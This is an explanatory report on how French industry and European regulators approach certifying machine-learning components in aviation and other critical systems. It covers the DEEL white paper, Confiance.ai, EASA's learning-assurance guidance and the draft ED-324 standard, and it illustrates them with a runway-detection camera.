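# Certifying machine learning in critical systems: the French industrial programme for trustworthy AI

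## Why does machine learning not fit existing safety certification?

Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product meets the applicable safety rules, based on evidence the maker supplies. Airliners and railway signalling cannot enter service without it. The rules for their software were developed for programs that engineers write line by line. In machine learning, a training procedure instead adjusts a large set of numbers until the program reproduces a collection of examples. From 2018, the French state and companies such as Airbus, Thales and Renault paid for research on what evidence would justify using a component made this way in a critical system. A system is critical if its failure can kill, injure or cause serious economic or environmental damage.

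A camera can help a landing aircraft find the runway. One piece of software locates the runway in each image, and another uses that location to calculate where the aircraft is. Landings today rely on two pilots, GPS and the Instrument Landing System, a set of radio beams from the ground. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), cameras could supplement or replace these aids as the industry moves toward single-pilot flight, but an error in locating the runway affects everything computed from it and could compromise the whole landing guidance.

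Before such a camera can guide a landing, its manufacturer has to convince an authority to certify it. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, describes certification as the evaluation of an argument that a system complies with the regulations. In practice, the argument relies on mature standards that the authority already accepts, and machine learning does not fit those standards.

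### How conventional avionics software gets approved

Before anyone writes code, safety engineers ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or gave wrong results. They assign each failure to one of five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. If a runway camera only draws a box on a display while two pilots can see the runway themselves, its failure might fall in one of the milder classes. If the camera steers the aircraft through the last seconds of a landing, with no pilot or instrument to check it, its failure would almost certainly count as catastrophic.

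The class limits how often the failure may occur. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), no single failure may disable a function such as flight control on a large transport aircraft, and the function may be lost at a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This is once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers cannot observe a rate this low, so they calculate it from the measured failure rates of individual parts and a model of how one failure leads to another.

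Software is left out of that calculation because a program does not wear out. It fails because someone made a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and it will fail the same way whenever the same conditions recur. Authorities therefore require a more rigorous development process when a failure would be more serious, and do not ask for a failure rate. The American, European and Canadian authorities all use the standard DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) to approve airborne software, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). It has five levels, from A for software whose failure would be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. The level determines which objectives the developer must meet and how much of the checking must be done by someone independent. Delseny and colleagues explain that stricter rules should leave fewer mistakes in the software.

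Suppose a warning must sound within one second if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer writes the code for this and records which requirement it serves. A tester writes one case that should set off the warning and several that should not. Tools then measure coverage, meaning which instructions and decisions in the code the tests have run. Code that no test has run points to a missing test or to code that serves no requirement. An inspector can then trace any line of code to the requirement behind it.

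### Training, test data and generalisation

Engineers have long found it nearly impossible to write rules of that kind for recognising objects in images. So developers collect pictures of landing approaches, and people mark the runway in each one. The model is usually a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions. During training, a loss function measures the gap between the model's output and the human mark, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. The developers keep some pictures out of training and test the finished model on them.

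What matters, though, is the next approach, perhaps in light that no picture in the collection shows. Generalisation is the model's ability to do well there. Write L(f(X), Y) for the loss when model f receives image X and the right answer is Y. Developers can compute the average loss over their N examples:

(1/N) Σ L(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)

Statisticians call this the empirical risk. Safety depends on the true risk, E[L(f(X), Y)], which is the average over every image the camera could capture in service, weighted by how often each occurs. Computing it requires knowing those frequencies exactly, and nobody does.

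A theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis bounds the gap between a model's error on its training data and its expected error on new data. At a chosen level of confidence, the bound grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of the model's complexity to the number of training examples. Delseny and colleagues calculate that holding the gap to 10⁻⁵ for a model of complexity 10⁵ takes about 10¹⁵ examples. They call this approach theoretically correct but practically intractable, though they add that researchers have proved tighter bounds in some cases.

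There is also an empirical reason for caution. Delseny and colleagues cite researchers who built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image-recognition collections. The researchers carefully followed the original procedure and did not try to make the task harder, but the accuracy of every leading model fell, by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet.

### What breaks

The first difficulty is that engineers cannot write a complete requirement for a machine learning system. They can still write that the camera must find the runway from a given distance to within so many pixels, but not what makes a patch of pixels a runway. The labelled images supply that part of the specification. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset must therefore count as part of the specification and be correct, complete and consistent, as a written requirement would be. Gaps in a million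 images are much harder to spot than a missing sentence. Training can also add behaviour that nobody asked for. In one well-known case, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A runway detector could similarly come to depend on approach lights, and this could go unnoticed until it was used on a runway without them.

Machine learning also breaks the link from requirement to code. An engineer can derive a constant in a conventional yaw controller from the physics of the aircraft. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) contrasts this with learned parameters, which come directly from neither physics nor requirements. If a weight is 0.07, the only explanation is that training produced that value. Engineers cannot read the intended function off the weights, so they cannot check by inspection that the model does what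 it should and nothing else.

Test coverage also gives little assurance for a neural network, because every image passes through the same multiplications and additions, whatever it shows. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, points out that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Researchers have proposed counting how many of the network's units respond strongly during testing, which does vary from image to image. But the network's behaviour depends on all the weights acting together, and checking units or weights one at a time gives little assurance about the combination.

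Machine learning also does not fit the division between parts that fail at some rate and software that contains mistakes, because a trained model has an error rate even when everyone involved did their job perfectly. Delseny and colleagues compare that rate with the risk that the system can accept. If the model's rate is far lower, following the existing standards is enough. If the two are similar, model errors and engineering mistakes together must stay within the limit. If the model's rate is far higher, careful development is not enough, and the designers must add something independent of the model to catch its errors. This last case clearly includes a camera that misreads one image in a thousand, used in a function with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

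*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* considers whether machine learning could be certified like other technologies that aviation already accepts without anyone fully understanding them. Modern processors are partly black boxes, but they have run for years in enormous numbers of phones and appliances, their makers publish the known faults, and a strict instruction set defines the operations software can use. A model trained for one aircraft function has no such history. Kalman filters, which estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, are a closer precedent because their behaviour depends on data as well as code. But a Kalman filter handles only a few quantities and contains a physical model of what it tracks, and a dedicated standard prescribes the type and number of tests. Copying that approach would mean writing a new standard for every learned function.

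For low-stakes uses, however, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a machine-learning component can satisfy the limited set of objectives that DO-178C applies at level D, despite major incompatibilities between machine-learning development and conventional software development. The argument does not extend to the levels where failure can kill people.

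Railways and carmakers face the same difficulty. The European railway software standard EN 50128 does not recommend AI above the lowest safety level. The car industry had to supplement its main standard, ISO 26262, because that standard deals with failures, and a camera can overlook a pedestrian even when every part works as designed. In aviation, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed the existing standards for software, hardware and systems against typical machine-learning development. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it found the traditional methods insufficient on their own.

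### The DEEL white paper

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, published in March 2021, is the fullest French statement of the problem. It came from the certification workgroup of DEEL, a French-Canadian research project on dependable and explainable learning. The paper lists 28 contributors from eleven organisations: Airbus, Apsys, Continental, Renault, Safran, Scalian, SNCF, Thales, the aerospace research centre ONERA, the defence procurement agency DGA and the Toulouse research institute IRT Saint Exupéry. Six came from the DGA, more than from any company. No regulator was among the authors, though an expert from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviewed the second version.

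The workgroup started in April 2019, and much of its early work was mutual teaching. Pagetti, who took part for ONERA, counts 48 sessions in which certification specialists from different industries and machine-learning researchers explained their fields to one another. The group then tried to follow each choice a developer makes, such as how to set the initial weights, through to its effect on the safety of the system. They gave this up as intractable, because training is too opaque. Instead they drew up a list of properties that should make a model easier to certify, and asked what stands in the way of demonstrating each one. Seven main challenges came out of this:

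1. Probabilistic assessment. Machine-learning engineers count errors per image, safety engineers count failures per hour. A detector that misses one obstacle in a thousand fails 0.06 times an hour in a city with an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times an hour in countryside with an obstacle every hour.
2. Resilience, the ability to keep operating after a fault. Designers of critical systems can run several differently built computers and let them vote. Two networks trained for the same task may go wrong on the same image, and it is hard to demonstrate that they won't.
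3. Specifiability. The dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Writing "person" instead leads to "human", and the definition never reaches anything a programmer could use.
4. Data quality and representativeness. A set of nearly 90,000 mammograms shows the same part of the body under calibrated conditions, so its makers can list what varies and sample accordingly. For video of an open environment nobody can draw up that list.
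5. Explainability. An operator who must take over within seconds needs to know what the system has stopped handling and what to do next, and an account of the model's inner logic could slow the response. An accident investigator needs the root cause.
6. Robustness. Researchers added noise too faint for a person to see to an ordinary photograph, and a network classified the result as an ostrich. Up to 2021, new attacks had broken each published defence within weeks.
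7. Verifiability. Testing on a vast number of images requires something that supplies the right answer for each, and a program able to do that would itself have to find runways. Simulation gets round this, since whoever generates the scene knows where the runway is, but then someone must show that simulated scenes resemble real ones. Pagetti (2023) sets footage of a real landing at Tarbes beside replicas made with Google Earth Studio and Microsoft Flight Simulator, and the resemblance is exactly what a certifier would have to judge.

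Some of these difficulties shrink if developers accept limits on the technique. The white paper, for example, considers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. The weights stay frozen from then on, so the authority examines the same model that will fly. This scope also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards.

The workgroup also started with techniques that have convenient properties and looked for problems they could solve. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of explicit tests, so engineers can write it out as ordinary software requirements. They can also prove properties of small neural networks mathematically. A method called Reluplex had already verified properties of a network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, including that it gives no unnecessary advice to turn.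 The network needed 3 megabytes, compared with 2 gigabytes for the lookup tables it replaced. Developers can also build a property into a network, for instance by constraining it so that it can only overestimate a quantity that would be dangerous to underestimate.

These restrictions help with explainability, robustness and verifiability, within limits. Reluplex could handle networks of eight layers of 300 units, and only for properties that engineers could express in linear terms. ACAS Xu was, in Pagetti's words, the "simplest situation", because the lookup tables already supplied the right answer. No such table exists for runways, and freezing the weights or shrinking the network does not settle what counts as a runway or whether the pictures represent the approaches that aircraft will fly in future.

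Delseny and colleagues presented their paper as a snapshot of unfinished work and did not claim to have a way of certifying machine learning. The chapter on probability opens with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. They considered their list of properties necessary but not sufficient. They left out cybersecurity and said little about moving a trained model onto an aircraft's computer. The workgroup did not agree on whether all the data must be representative or only the test set. Each of the seven chapters ends with questions for researchers, including how to prove that a dataset represents the conditions in which the component is meant to work.

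Work on answers began soon after. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applied structured safety arguments to ACAS Xu, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list the white paper among the sources for a new aviation standard on learned components. The runway camera has been a harder case. EASA asks in its guidance for evidence about how a learned system represents its surroundings, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) still describes the technical means of providing that evidence for neural networks as an open problem.

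## Who built the French programme, and what was it for?

The DEEL workgroup was part of an effort that began in March 2018. That month Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, delivered a report on artificial intelligence to the French government, and President Macron announced a national strategy called AI for Humanity, with €1.5 billion of public money. Villani recommended that France concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence. In health, transport and defence, an authority usually has to approve a product before anyone can use it. Villani also proposed a small network of institutes where universities and companies would work on AI together.

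### From Villani to Confiance.ai

The CEA, France's atomic energy commission, has an institute near Paris called List that works on digital systems. Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, dates the CEA's strategy on trusted AI to 2018, and according to his biography, he was in charge of building the programme from 2019. He writes that the CEA acted because AI developers' habits clashed with the demands of established safety engineering. Its first steps included workshops that brought AI developers and safety engineers together, which drew large audiences.

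DEEL also started in 2018, with teams in Toulouse and Montréal. Two French institutes, IRT Saint Exupéry and ANITI, manage it with three Québec bodies: IVADO, the aerospace research consortium CRIAQ, and IID at Université Laval. An IRT is a technological research institute where public researchers and company engineers share projects. IRT Saint Exupéry reports that the first phase, from 2018 to 2023, involved €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them industrial, and produced more than 80 publications, eight software libraries and over 100 deliveries to the industrial partners. The organisers modelled DEEL on the research departments of the big digital companies, so they publish results, release much of the code, and seat researchers next to engineers from several firms.

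IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEpendable & Explainable Learning* (2021), a one-page fact sheet, describes the programme's purpose as providing tools that let companies "secure and certify" critical systems with AI functions "in a short time". Certification was still the goal when a second, four-year phase began in January 2024. This phase includes work on text, combinations of text and images, and reinforcement learning, which the white paper had set aside.

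ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, opened in 2019 as one of four institutes that came out of Villani's proposal. In 2024 the state renewed its support and made ANITI one of nine national "AI clusters". Claire Pagetti of ONERA, who took part in the DEEL workgroup, holds a chair (a research team under a named scientist) in ANITI's programme "Acceptable, certifiable & collaborative AI". ANITI describes certification as too large a subject for one team, so the chair concentrates on running learned components safely on new generations of processors and on formally verifying that the whole system behaves safely. Two Airbus researchers collaborate with the chair, and its members also sit on EUROCAE WG-114/SAE G-34, the joint European and American committee that is preparing the aviation standard for machine learning. Much of the Toulouse work comes from a fairly small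 group of people who take part in DEEL, ANITI and that committee.

The state's Innovation Council then launched a *Grand Défi* ("grand challenge"), a type of public investment programme for disruptive technology, to secure and certify systems that use AI and make them more reliable. *The wall of safety for AI* (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022) describes the programme's three pillars, which cover standards and regulation, the evaluation of applications, and technology. The technology pillar, Confiance.ai, was the largest technological research programme in the national AI plan.

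Confiance.ai (*confiance* means trust) started in January 2021 under the leadership of IRT SystemX, an institute for digital engineering at Paris-Saclay. Its own press release, *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021), gives a budget of €45 million over four years and 13 core partners. Nine were companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The other four were the CEA, the computer science institute Inria, IRT SystemX and IRT Saint Exupéry. The release also lists more than 300 full-time equivalents. For 300 people over four years, the budget would come to €37,500 per person per year, too little to employ an engineer in France, so the figure is probably in person-years or includes staff whom the partners paid separately.

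The partners supplied the problems to work on. The first six were reading road scenes from a car's camera, checking welds, predicting demand for liquid air, interpreting aerial photographs, visually inspecting industrial parts, and preventing drone collisions (the ACAS Xu system). Eleven laboratories joined during 2021 through an open call, and start-ups joined later. By March 2024 the programme had nearly fifty partners, according to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024). That month the founders published an engineering method and a catalogue of software components, many of them open source.

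Confiance.ai drew directly on the Toulouse work. In its first year, for example, engineers used Xplique and GemsAI, two software libraries from DEEL and ANITI, to highlight which parts of a weld photograph had influenced a neural network's output.

Québec also has a sister programme with almost the same name, Confiance IA, which is separate from DEEL. In it, companies from different industries work on generic use cases and develop shared methods for measuring how far an AI system can be trusted. The Computer Research Institute of Montréal acts as its trustee. The French and Québec programmes had worked together for over a year when they signed a memorandum of understanding in 2024, and IRT SystemX expected them to share use cases and tools.

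### Trust as the obstacle

Renault had a neural network that judged photographs of chassis welds very well, but the factory's quality managers would not rely on it because a bad weld can endanger the people in the car. Braunschweig and colleagues call this "a hard issue of acceptability", and they built the programme around cases like it. To bring in a use case, a company had to show that an authority, which could be a regulator or the company's own quality department, had objected to the AI feature. The company also had to make the data available and involve the person responsible for the product. The research was then supposed to produce arguments that would persuade the objector.

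Senior managers from Thales, Sopra Steria and Air Liquide all insisted at the programme's public event in March 2024 that there can be no AI projects in critical settings without trust, according to the trade publication LeMagIT in *IA industrielle* (2024). Emmanuelle Escorihuela of Airbus gave the example of a model that recognises runways. Airbus cannot put it into production if nobody can audit or explain its results, even if it lands the aircraft correctly every time.

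Braunschweig and colleagues, who worked at SystemX, Renault and the CEA, describe this problem as one of five "walls" that AI might hit: trust, energy, security, interaction with humans, and "inhumanity". Any one of them, they argue, could stop progress and bring on a third "AI winter" like those of the 1970s and 1990s, when funding and interest collapsed. They open with this threat to AI's own future, that people will reject the technology and funding will disappear. They are also concerned about accidents, and warn that an attack on a car's vision system could make the car accelerate when it should stop.

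International standards bodies list fairness, privacy, accountability and environmental impact under "trust", along with safety and reliability. Braunschweig and colleagues chose this broad word to leave room for anything that would make AI beneficial, but they admit that in the first phases "'Trustworthy' could be understood as 'Safe'".

By "safe" they meant a property that engineers build into a product and then demonstrate. Terrier explains this by contrasting engineers with people who study how AI is used. People who study its use care most about whether the public will accept it, and so about fairness, transparency and explanations for the user. Engineers ask whether they can qualify the system for a given use, so they focus on reliability, robustness, cybersecurity and traceability. Terrier thinks that a trustworthy system needs both, but that the engineering view predominates in critical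 systems. Confiance.ai therefore covered a component's life cycle, from data management through training and verification to deployment, and also worked on engineering and certification methods. One early goal was a component that monitors its own operating conditions, warns when it nears their limits and stops when it exceeds them.

This view also explains why Terrier welcomes regulation. He argues that nobody can certify any level of safety where no rule or standard exists. He credits the European Union's AI Act with laying the foundations.

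The state's aims were mainly economic. Bruno Bonnell, who runs the national investment plan France 2030, said the plan had funded Confiance.ai to turn good French AI research into industrial leadership. Guillaume Avrin, who coordinates the national AI strategy, spoke of helping industry develop AI systems securely and prepare for the AI Act. The 2021 press release promised a "sovereign" software platform, and by 2024 the partners hoped their methods would become a worldwide de facto standard. IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* now describes the goal as European autonomy and a "third way" for AI.

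The founders' claims for the results were more modest than these ambitions. According to Braunschweig and colleagues, many of the AI features that companies brought in were prototypes or still in development, and nobody expected to see them in critical systems soon. The first year dealt with low-criticality uses, such as those with a human still in the loop. The programme was meant to supply methods rather than certify products itself, and each company would try the methods on its own systems, including confidential ones it could not share. Braunschweig and colleagues thought the confidential systems might test the methods better, because nobody had designed the methods around them.

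### Why this view prevailed

The government believed that French industry would lose competitiveness without AI, and the companies said they could not use AI in critical products without evidence that it was safe. Terrier adds that the government launched Confiance.ai because existing tools could not simply be adapted, since somebody first had to work out which methods suited each kind of AI and each use. Thales' *Trustworthy AI* presents the programme as part of the company's long practice of designing systems that must stay reliable for years and make traceable decisions.

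The rest of the explanation is inference, though the evidence for it is fairly good. The most obvious factor is who took part. Airbus, Safran, Thales, Naval Group, Renault and Valeo make aircraft, engines, defence electronics, warships, cars and car parts, so their engineers were used to proving a product's safety to somebody else before selling it. None of the nine founding companies had general-purpose AI models as its main business. The entry rule for use cases also favoured a focus on certification, because a company could only bring a problem that an authority had already objected to, and such problems tend to look like certification problems.

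The research institutes had their own tradition in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program does what its specification requires. Terrier had spent decades on these methods and on tools for critical software. He recalls a well-known 1979 paper that declared program verification "bound to fail". Certification processes in aviation, railways and nuclear power now recommend formal methods, and he thinks AI today is where ordinary software was in the 1980s. People who have watched a seemingly impossible problem become routine engineering may well expect it to happen again. But Terrier himself points out that the analogy is imperfect because many learned components still lack a precise specification.

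The technology of the time probably also mattered. The founders planned Confiance.ai before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and their first cases were networks that classified an image or predicted a number. It makes sense to ask how often a network that inspects welds is wrong, and under what conditions. The central question in alignment research, whether a system pursues the aims its makers intended, hardly comes up for such a network.

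The founders knew of other approaches to AI safety. Braunschweig and colleagues cite *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping AI under human control, but say they treat its subject as a matter of interaction between people and machines. The interaction problems they discuss are mostly misunderstandings, such as a system that misreads an instruction and targets a friendly vehicle. Their fifth wall, "inhumanity", covers the common sense, causal reasoning and deliberate thought that machines lack. They accept that progress in these areas could completely change the safety of AI. They left them out because they seemed to need long-term research, and Confiance.ai had four years to produce tools that factories could use.

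### After the money ran out

Confiance.ai ended in September 2024. Its partners had already announced that a permanent body, at first called a foundation, would look after the method and the software. The AI news site ActuIA reported other offshoots, including a specialised master's degree, compliance tools from Airbus Protect and a planned start-up.

Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales, six of the thirteen founders, led a year of incubation with funding from France 2030. They tested a membership model and made about 30 open-source releases. In September 2025 the project became the European Trustworthy AI Association, an international non-profit under Belgian law with its registered office in Brussels. The founders announced it at a summit in Paris-Saclay. LeMagIT's *Trustworthy AI Association* reports that speakers from Siemens Mobility and Thales argued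 again at the summit for proof before AI is used in trains and weapons.

The European Trustworthy AI Association inherited more than 130 methodological guidelines and 50 tools, according to its paper *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). In November 2025 it had more than 30 member organisations, including laboratories in Canada, the United Kingdom and six countries in continental Europe. Members share the cost of maintaining the tools and can get expert support and training. The association compares its task to solving the "software crisis" of the late 1960s, when programs were unreliable and late until engineers agreed on how to build them. For 2026 it planned to recruit more members across Europe, add tools and contribute to standards.

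New research for the association's collection now comes from CSIA (short for "trust in AI systems" in French), a separate 48-month project that SystemX launched in June 2026. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) lists six industrial partners: Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and two smaller companies, Octopize and Safenai. The academic partners are ONERA, Paris-Saclay University and SystemX. Airbus, Renault, Valeo, Air Liquide and Atos, all founders of Confiance.ai, are not among the partners listed, though the project is open to newcomers.

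CSIA covers generative AI and hybrid AI, which combines learned components with physical models or explicit rules. Confiance.ai had largely left both for later. CSIA will test the new methods on about ten use cases, including a chatbot that answers questions about past flights, a tool that helps air traffic controllers sequence arrivals and departures, and a system that plans ships' routes using deep reinforcement learning.

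## What must be shown before a learned component can fly?

In March 2020, a year before the DEEL white paper, EASA published a first outline of an answer with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up that builds camera systems for pilots. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, helped to define learning assurance, which is assurance applied to data, training and the trained model. EASA expected the report's "W-shaped" development cycle to become key to certifying machine learning. A second joint project, from July 2020 to May 2021, also considered running neural networks on graphics processors.

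Europe still has no final rule on what a manufacturer must show. It has EASA's guidance, a proposed rule and a draft industry standard, and learning assurance is central to all three.

### The W-shaped lifecycle

Engineers usually draw the development of a system as a V. They break the requirements into smaller pieces down the left side until they reach code, then test each piece against the matching requirement up the right side. A learned component needs two Vs because the model exists in two forms. Developers train it on large computers on the ground, then convert it for a small processor on the aircraft, and the conversion can change how the model behaves.

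Suppose a manufacturer wants to certify a runway camera that draws a box around the runway on a cockpit display. Safety engineers have already classified the possible failures. The first V starts when the manufacturer writes down what the component must do. It might have to find the corners of the runway to within five pixels from three nautical miles away, ten times a second, and miss the runway in at most one image in 10,000. The requirements also state the operational design domain (ODD), the range of light, weather and runway types in which the component must meet them. This step produces a requirements document and a list of data requirements, and reviewers compare both with the safety assessment.

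The developers then divide their labelled images into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set that they don't use until the end. They record where each image came from and how often two people disagreed about the corners, and they have to show that the images cover the ODD. At ten frames a second, a single approach yields hundreds of nearly identical pictures. If some of these go into the training set and others into the test set, the model will score well on pictures that are almost the same as those it was trained on. It is safer to keep all the images from a flight, or even from an airport, in the same set.

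Before training, the developers write down the type of network, the loss function, the training settings and the score the model must reach, so that nobody can lower the required score afterwards. During training, they keep a log detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work, including the versions of the data and software, the random starting values and the results of rejected models. The log and the evidence about the data have to take the place of the traceability used for ordinary code.

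The first V ends with verification of the trained model on the development computer. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000 and n = 30,000 that is about 5%, so 30,000 independent images without a miss would support the requirement at 95% confidence. But frames from the same approach are not independent, so the manufacturer needs far more than 30,000 frames for the same confidence. Engineers also break the results down by condition, because a model with a good average can still fail at dusk. They add blur, glare or raindrops to see how quickly performance drops. The verification report contains all these results, including the failures.

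The second V begins with the conversion. To save memory and time, engineers may store each weight in 8 bits instead of the 32 used in training. This leaves about 250 possible values between −1 and 1, so a weight of 0.07 might become 0.071. One such change hardly matters, but millions together could shift the box. The engineers document and justify every change. The resulting code and electronics then follow the usual standards, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware.

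Next they run the test images again on the aircraft's hardware and compare the boxes with those from the original model. They also measure the longest time the processor takes to process an image. At 140 knots an aircraft covers about 72 metres a second, so a box that arrives 0.2 seconds late shows where the runway was 14 metres ago.

Two checks remain. Someone independent of the developers reviews the data and the training to confirm that the images met the requirements set for them at the start of the project and that nobody tuned the model on the test set. The team then tests the finished component against its original requirements and tests the complete system in simulators and in flight.

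All this lets an authority inspect how a model was developed, but following the W does not reduce the amount of flying needed to demonstrate a failure rate statistically. The usual limit for a failure classed as major, the middle of the five classes, is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. By the same calculation as above, demonstrating that rate by flying alone would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight. So part of the confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a second instrument that detects the camera's errors or a pilot who can see the runway.

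### How much evidence does EASA want?

The amount of evidence depends on the risk and on how heavily people rely on the system. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI by the role that remains for the human:

| AI level | What the AI does | A runway camera at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts landing footage after the flight |
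| 1 | Helps a person take in information or decide | Draws a box on the pilots' display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers while a pilot watches and can take over |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands the aircraft with nobody at the controls |

These AI levels are separate from the software levels A to E, which depend on how dangerous an error would be. A box on a display is Level 1 AI no matter how dangerous a wrong box would be.

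On generalisation, EASA suggests that authorities ask how developers selected and labelled the data, whether the data are representative, and how the developers verified that the model's performance carries over to new data. On robustness, the evidence should cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and the manufacturer should connect it to the aircraft's safety assessment. For the camera, the evidence would have to include the model's scores on blurred images, how often such blur occurs in service, and what the pilots would do with the resulting box.

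What counts as an explanation depends on who needs it. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 separates explainability for development and post-operation analysis from the explanations a system should give its user during operation. For example, an engineer may want to know which pixels moved a corner of a bounding box, while a pilot needs to know whether to trust the box now.

EASA also expects humans to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system. Its paper says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet a minute, a pilot at 200 feet has about 17 seconds before touchdown. If a Level 2 camera starts steering towards a taxiway at that height, the pilot must notice the error, disbelieve the display and take over within that time. The manufacturer would have to show in a simulator that ordinary crews can do this,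 including crews who have seen the camera work perfectly for months. Crews might also get worse at landing without the camera. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, includes this risk of "de-skilling" in the ethics assessment.

The work continues after approval because airports replace their lights and repaint their markings. EASA suggests asking how the operator will detect that performance has declined.

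### From guidance to rules

EASA has moved towards rules in stages. Its first concept paper, in December 2021, covered Level 1. The 283-page 2024 edition added Level 2 and partly applies the guidelines to several examples, including a visual landing system from Daedalean. It states that the guidance is not definitive and does not guarantee approval. Even so, by May 2023 EASA was already applying the guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements that an authority writes for a product with features the existing rules did not foresee.

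The first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The group that helped write it included Thales, Boeing, Amazon and the American aviation authority, the FAA. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA wants the rules to encourage "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas.

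NPA 2025-07 is a general framework. A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026, is supposed to apply it to individual areas of aviation. Until then, manufacturers cannot tell exactly how the framework will enter the rules for their products. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

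Meanwhile the guidance has moved further ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. It also covers operations where the human is remote or absent. This is the last concept paper planned in the agency's current roadmap.

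### ED-324/ARP6983, the missing standard

Manufacturers also need an agreed way to meet the rules, as DO-178C provides for ordinary software. For machine learning this is supposed to be ED-324/ARP6983, a single document with European and American numbers. The joint committee WG-114/G-34 has worked on it since 2019 for SAE International and EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment. French industry is well placed on the committee. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales as chairs. The committee has also worked closely with regulators, and SAE International's *SAE Update* (2024) reports that the committee compared its objectives with those in EASA's concept paper.

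The seventh draft covers equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic control, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It accepts only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, the same restriction the DEEL workgroup chose. It leaves out information security and human factors, which separate subgroups are working on. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft fully without assessing whether a pilot can use the runway box or whether someone could tamper with the images.

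The draft's basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. For the camera, the constituent would include the code that crops and rescales each image before the network receives it. This is sensible because a rescaling mistake can make a good model produce wrong results, and testing the network alone would not reveal it.

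SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". A model that is expected to misread some images can still be correct if the requirement allows for errors. For example, if the requirement permits one miss in 10,000 images, a model that misses one in 20,000 is correct. The hard part is choosing the permitted miss rate and showing that the rest of the system can handle the remaining misses.

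The draft also covers software only up to level C, which corresponds to major failures. These reduce safety margins or add noticeably to the crew's workload, but engineers do not expect them to destroy the aircraft. A camera that steers the last seconds of a landing on its own would need level A, so the draft would not cover it. Existing rules for aircraft systems can allow a lower level for one component when an independent component, built to a higher level, protects the same function. A level C camera might therefore take part in a more critical function if a conventional component could catch its mistakes.

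Publication has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE once gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the target had moved to June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning are due to follow in June 2027.

### Making the whole argument explicit

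Someone who follows DO-178C rarely has to explain why its objectives make software safe, since decades of use have settled that. Machine learning has no such history, so several French groups turned to the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil made the form common, and AI laboratories have since taken it up. A very small case for the runway camera might look like this:

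| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its ODD, the camera shows pilots a misleading box on at most one approach in 1,000. |
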